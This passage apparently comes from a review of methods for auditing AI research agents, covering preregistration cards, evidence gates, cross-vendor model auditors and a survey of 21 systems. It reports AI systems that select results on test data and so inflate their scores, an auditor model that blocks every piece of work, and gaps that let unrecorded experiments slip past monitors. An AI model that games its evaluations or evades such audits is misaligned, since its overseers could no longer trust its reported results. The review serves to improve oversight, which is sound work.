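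| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems therefore use the test data as a selection set, so the test scores in their papers are subject to the winner's curse. The experiment doesn't show how large the inflation is. Someone who reads only the paper wouldn't know about the problem. Hiding the test scores from the scoring step would solve it.

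### Papers, logs and code

The researchers then tested how well an auditor, another language model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect these four problems. For each problem, it judged 200 research projects, half of which had the problem. It judged each project once with only the paper and once with the paper, logs and code.

| Problem | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
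| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

Given only the paper, the auditor performed close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. With logs and code as well, it caught 78% of the problems but also flagged 30% of the sound projects. These false alarms matter more when problems are rare. If 100 of 1,000 projects have a given problem, the auditor will flag about 78 of them along with 270 sound ones, and a person still has to check each flag.

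The auditor may do worse on real cases of leakage and metric misuse. The systems produced few or none, so the researchers planted them by hand and, for leakage, edited the logs to match. A real leak might leave fewer traces. The comparison also doesn't show whether the logs or the code helped more. Even so, the improvement is large enough to support the researchers' recommendation that journals and conferences require both logs and code for AI-generated papers.

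### Predictions and protocols fixed in advance

An ordinary log records what happened but not what the agents predicted. In the robot navigation loop by Zhang and colleagues, the agents fill in a card for each experiment before training starts. They write down why they are running the experiment, what result they predict and what result would refute the prediction. These fields can't change once the experiment runs, so the card serves as a small preregistration. The score and analysis later go on the same card.

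Zhang and colleagues ran two versions of the loop, one of which could consult a model of the researcher's preferences. Each version completed 27 experiments. One refuted 20 of its own predictions and the other refuted 19. In one case, a change improved the score by 2.6 points, but the loop recorded the prediction as refuted because the prediction on the card was a gain of at least 3. A later audit of the code from all 22 series of experiments found no violations of the fixed rules, such as changes to the evaluation.

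From this, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the structure of the loop is enough to keep it from drifting towards small refinements. But both versions used the cards, so comparing them can't show what the cards contributed. The loop that drifted was an earlier one that also differed in other ways. The experiments do show that a loop with cards can record its failures honestly.

The cards also don't correct for selection. The highest score, 92.4, came from the best of five settings, chosen on the evaluation data. The paper discloses this, but the score is still probably too high. The loop first ran each experiment with one random seed and added two more only if the result looked promising, so the three-seed average still includes any luck in the first seed.

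Yang and colleagues apply the same idea to the rules of the search. Their trading loop, EvoQuantLab, runs in cycles, and for each one the software freezes a protocol that fixes the data, the building blocks for trading signals, the evaluation rules and the number of trials. A review after the cycle can change the protocol only for the next cycle. The new version gets its own hash, and old results stay attached to the old version, so an auditor can see whether a rule changed before or after a given result.

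A full count of trials also makes it possible to test the search as a whole:

1. Record the best score from the loop's T trials.
2. Shuffle the data in blocks to remove any real signal, and run another search with T trials. Repeat this B times.
3. Count the shuffled searches whose best score is at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by B + 1.

If 4 of 99 shuffled searches match or beat the real one, the p-value is 5/100, or 0.05. If the log left out half of the real trials, the shuffled searches would be too short and the p-value would tend to be too small.

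Yang and colleagues also tested the loop on data from after the search. For each of three markets, they used the signal that had done best in development. The average information ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, was 2.5, compared with 0.96 for the best competing system. But the tests lasted only 10 to 15 weeks. Over that period, an annualized information ratio has a standard error of about 2 for one market and more than 1 for the average of three, so the lead could be due to chance.

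Removing the review between cycles reduced the ratio on cryptocurrency data from 3.7 to 0.75, which is just as uncertain. No experiment isolated the effect of the rule that changes must wait for the next cycle. That rule can't prevent overfitting to the development data, which every cycle reuses. Outside auditors will need the trial records to check any of this, and Yang and colleagues have promised to release them.

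### Claims linked to evidence

*ResearchLoop* (Xia and Wang, 2026) describes a system that records every claim intended for a paper. Each entry lists the research question, the evidence needed and the claim's status, such as planned, admitted, blocked or contradicted. A claim can appear as a finding only after it passes an evidence gate, a program that checks for the required files. Blocked and contradicted claims stay in the record.

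The gates don't measure the quality of the evidence. For example, the gate for the claim that ResearchLoop reduces unsupported claims passes if a list of runs, a fixed baseline and an audit file all exist, whatever they contain. A person has to write the gate and decide how far the evidence supports the claim.

Xia and Wang tested the system on 16 artificial data-analysis tasks with one open model, Qwen3.6-27B. About 5% of its claims were unsupported, compared with 13% for an unstructured prompt, but the difference was not significant in a test across tasks (p = 0.08). The scoring script counted a claim as supported if it referred to an existing file, table, metric or calculation, so a false claim with a valid reference would pass. The study shows that a system built around evidence links produces more of them, but it does not show that the system's claims are more often true.

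The record also contains an earlier study of 225 runs in which the evidence gate had no effect. The final study used a corrected scoring script and found that removing the gate raised the share of unsupported claims by 5.4 points. Many papers would have left out the earlier study, and its result is a good reason to be cautious about the later one. Xia and Wang also used ResearchLoop to manage their own report, which shows that the method can work for one project run by its designers.

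### An auditor from another company

In the systems so far, agents and software from a single project keep the records. Dong and Chen (2026), in *CrossAudit*, propose that a model from a different company should check the work as it goes along:

1. The research agent saves a piece of work in a version-controlled repository.
2. Scripts check things like units and missing sources. No model can overrule a failure at this step.
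3. The other company's model compares the work with a rulebook written by a person. It can block the work only by citing a rule.
4. The agent revises the work if necessary. After three rounds, any remaining dispute goes to a person.

A variant of this system runs in a chemistry project, where OpenAI's Codex audits an agent based on Claude. Over 21 audits, Codex raised 23 distinct problems, and later audits confirmed that 20 had been fixed. A typical audit took six minutes. The project had no comparison without the auditor, so we can't tell how many of the problems someone would have found anyway.

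Dong and Chen also ran a trial with 30 artificial pieces of work. Ten were clean, and the other 20 contained a total of 43 planted defects.

| Auditor | Defects found (of 43) | Clean pieces blocked (of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scripts | 17 | 0 |
| Claude | 38 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41 | 10 |

GPT-5.1 found the most defects, but it blocked all 30 pieces, so its verdicts did not distinguish one piece from another. The main cause seems to have been a rule that required a unit and a source for "each numeric entry", which GPT-5.1 applied more literally than Claude did. With such an auditor, a person would have to review every piece, and the system would save no time.

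A cross-vendor audit of the project's own files found other faults in the trial. The answer key had been public from the start, and Dong and Chen had changed the scoring after seeing the outputs, which raised Claude's result from 38 to 43. They accepted the findings, published them and went back to the original score. This episode is better evidence for the method than the trial itself, though it is a single case.

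Some of the design is still a proposal. The software saves the audit reports but not the raw exchanges with the model, and it reads the auditing model's identity from a settings file without verifying it.

### An audit of 21 systems

*Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system can complete every step of a research project without anyone outside it testing its findings. The researchers examined 21 systems based on language models for three problems. They rated a problem as strong if the system's design does nothing effective about it, and as weak if the design partly remedies it.

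| Problem | Strong | Weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single score decides what the system keeps | 17 | 4 |
| All validation comes from inside the system | 15 | 6 |
| The work ends in a score or paper, with no route for other researchers to challenge or reuse it | 19 | 2 |

None of the 21 systems had fully solved any of the three problems. Twelve, including Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, had all three in strong form. Some systems partly addressed the second problem by checking citations or using a different model for review. To solve it fully, a system has to wait for an outside check before it accepts a result. A few systems outside this group do so, such as Robin, which waits for laboratory tests of the drug candidates it proposes.

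Wang and colleagues argue that internal checks can't replace external ones because the model that produces a result and the model that checks it may make the same mistakes, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Adding an external check at the end isn't enough either, since the loop may already have built on an error.

The counts describe how the systems are designed, not how many of their findings are false. Several of the 21 systems are closely related to Karpathy's autoresearch, so the set doesn't represent 21 independent design choices. The coding also treats benchmark scores as internal validation, the same category as a model reviewing its own work. That seems too strict for a hidden test set scored by fixed code, which doesn't share a language model's blind spots. Such a test can show that an improvement is real on that kind of data, though not that it matters to other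 researchers.

### Shared mistakes, missing entries and the cost of replication

Adding a second auditor helps only if it makes different mistakes. The auditor with access to logs and code missed about 22% of problems. A second, equally good auditor would reduce this to about 5% if its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, but would leave it at 22% if it missed exactly the same problems. With unrelated mistakes, however, the share of sound projects flagged by at least one auditor would rise from 30% to 51%.

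Dong and Chen used a model from another company to make the two models' mistakes less similar, but they did not measure whether it does. They chose this design partly because language models tend to prefer their own output, though they also cite later studies that attribute much of this preference to real differences in quality. Models from different companies probably learn from much of the same text, so an error in the published literature could mislead both.

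Scripts avoid this problem when a fixed rule can decide the answer. While preparing a follow-up study, Dong and Chen had a model check whether pairs of energy values agreed after a unit conversion. The model gave the right conversion factor but made multiplication errors up to 20 times as large as the discrepancy it was judging. It marked two correct pairs as contradictory, while a four-line script got them right.

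Even a perfect auditor can check only what is in the record. A hash can show that nobody has altered an entry, but not that every experiment was recorded. CrossAudit doesn't supervise the person running it, who could repeat an audit until the work passes or publish only the favorable part of the record. The records of Zhang and colleagues' loop omit the researchers' conversations with their collaborators, which may have influenced what the loop tried.

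Independent replication depends much less on the record. Another team can run the final method with new seeds on unused data, as in the 64-item audit by Hu and Tang. This is quick if a training run takes five minutes. Checking whether the loop would find the same thing again means repeating the whole search, which takes about 17 hours for 200 such runs. Larger projects, such as the six-day ones in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, take far longer to repeat.

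Waiting for new data can take longer than running the loop. One run of EvoQuantLab took 22 hours and about $9 in language model fees, but another team would have to wait more than three months to repeat its test on new stock market data.
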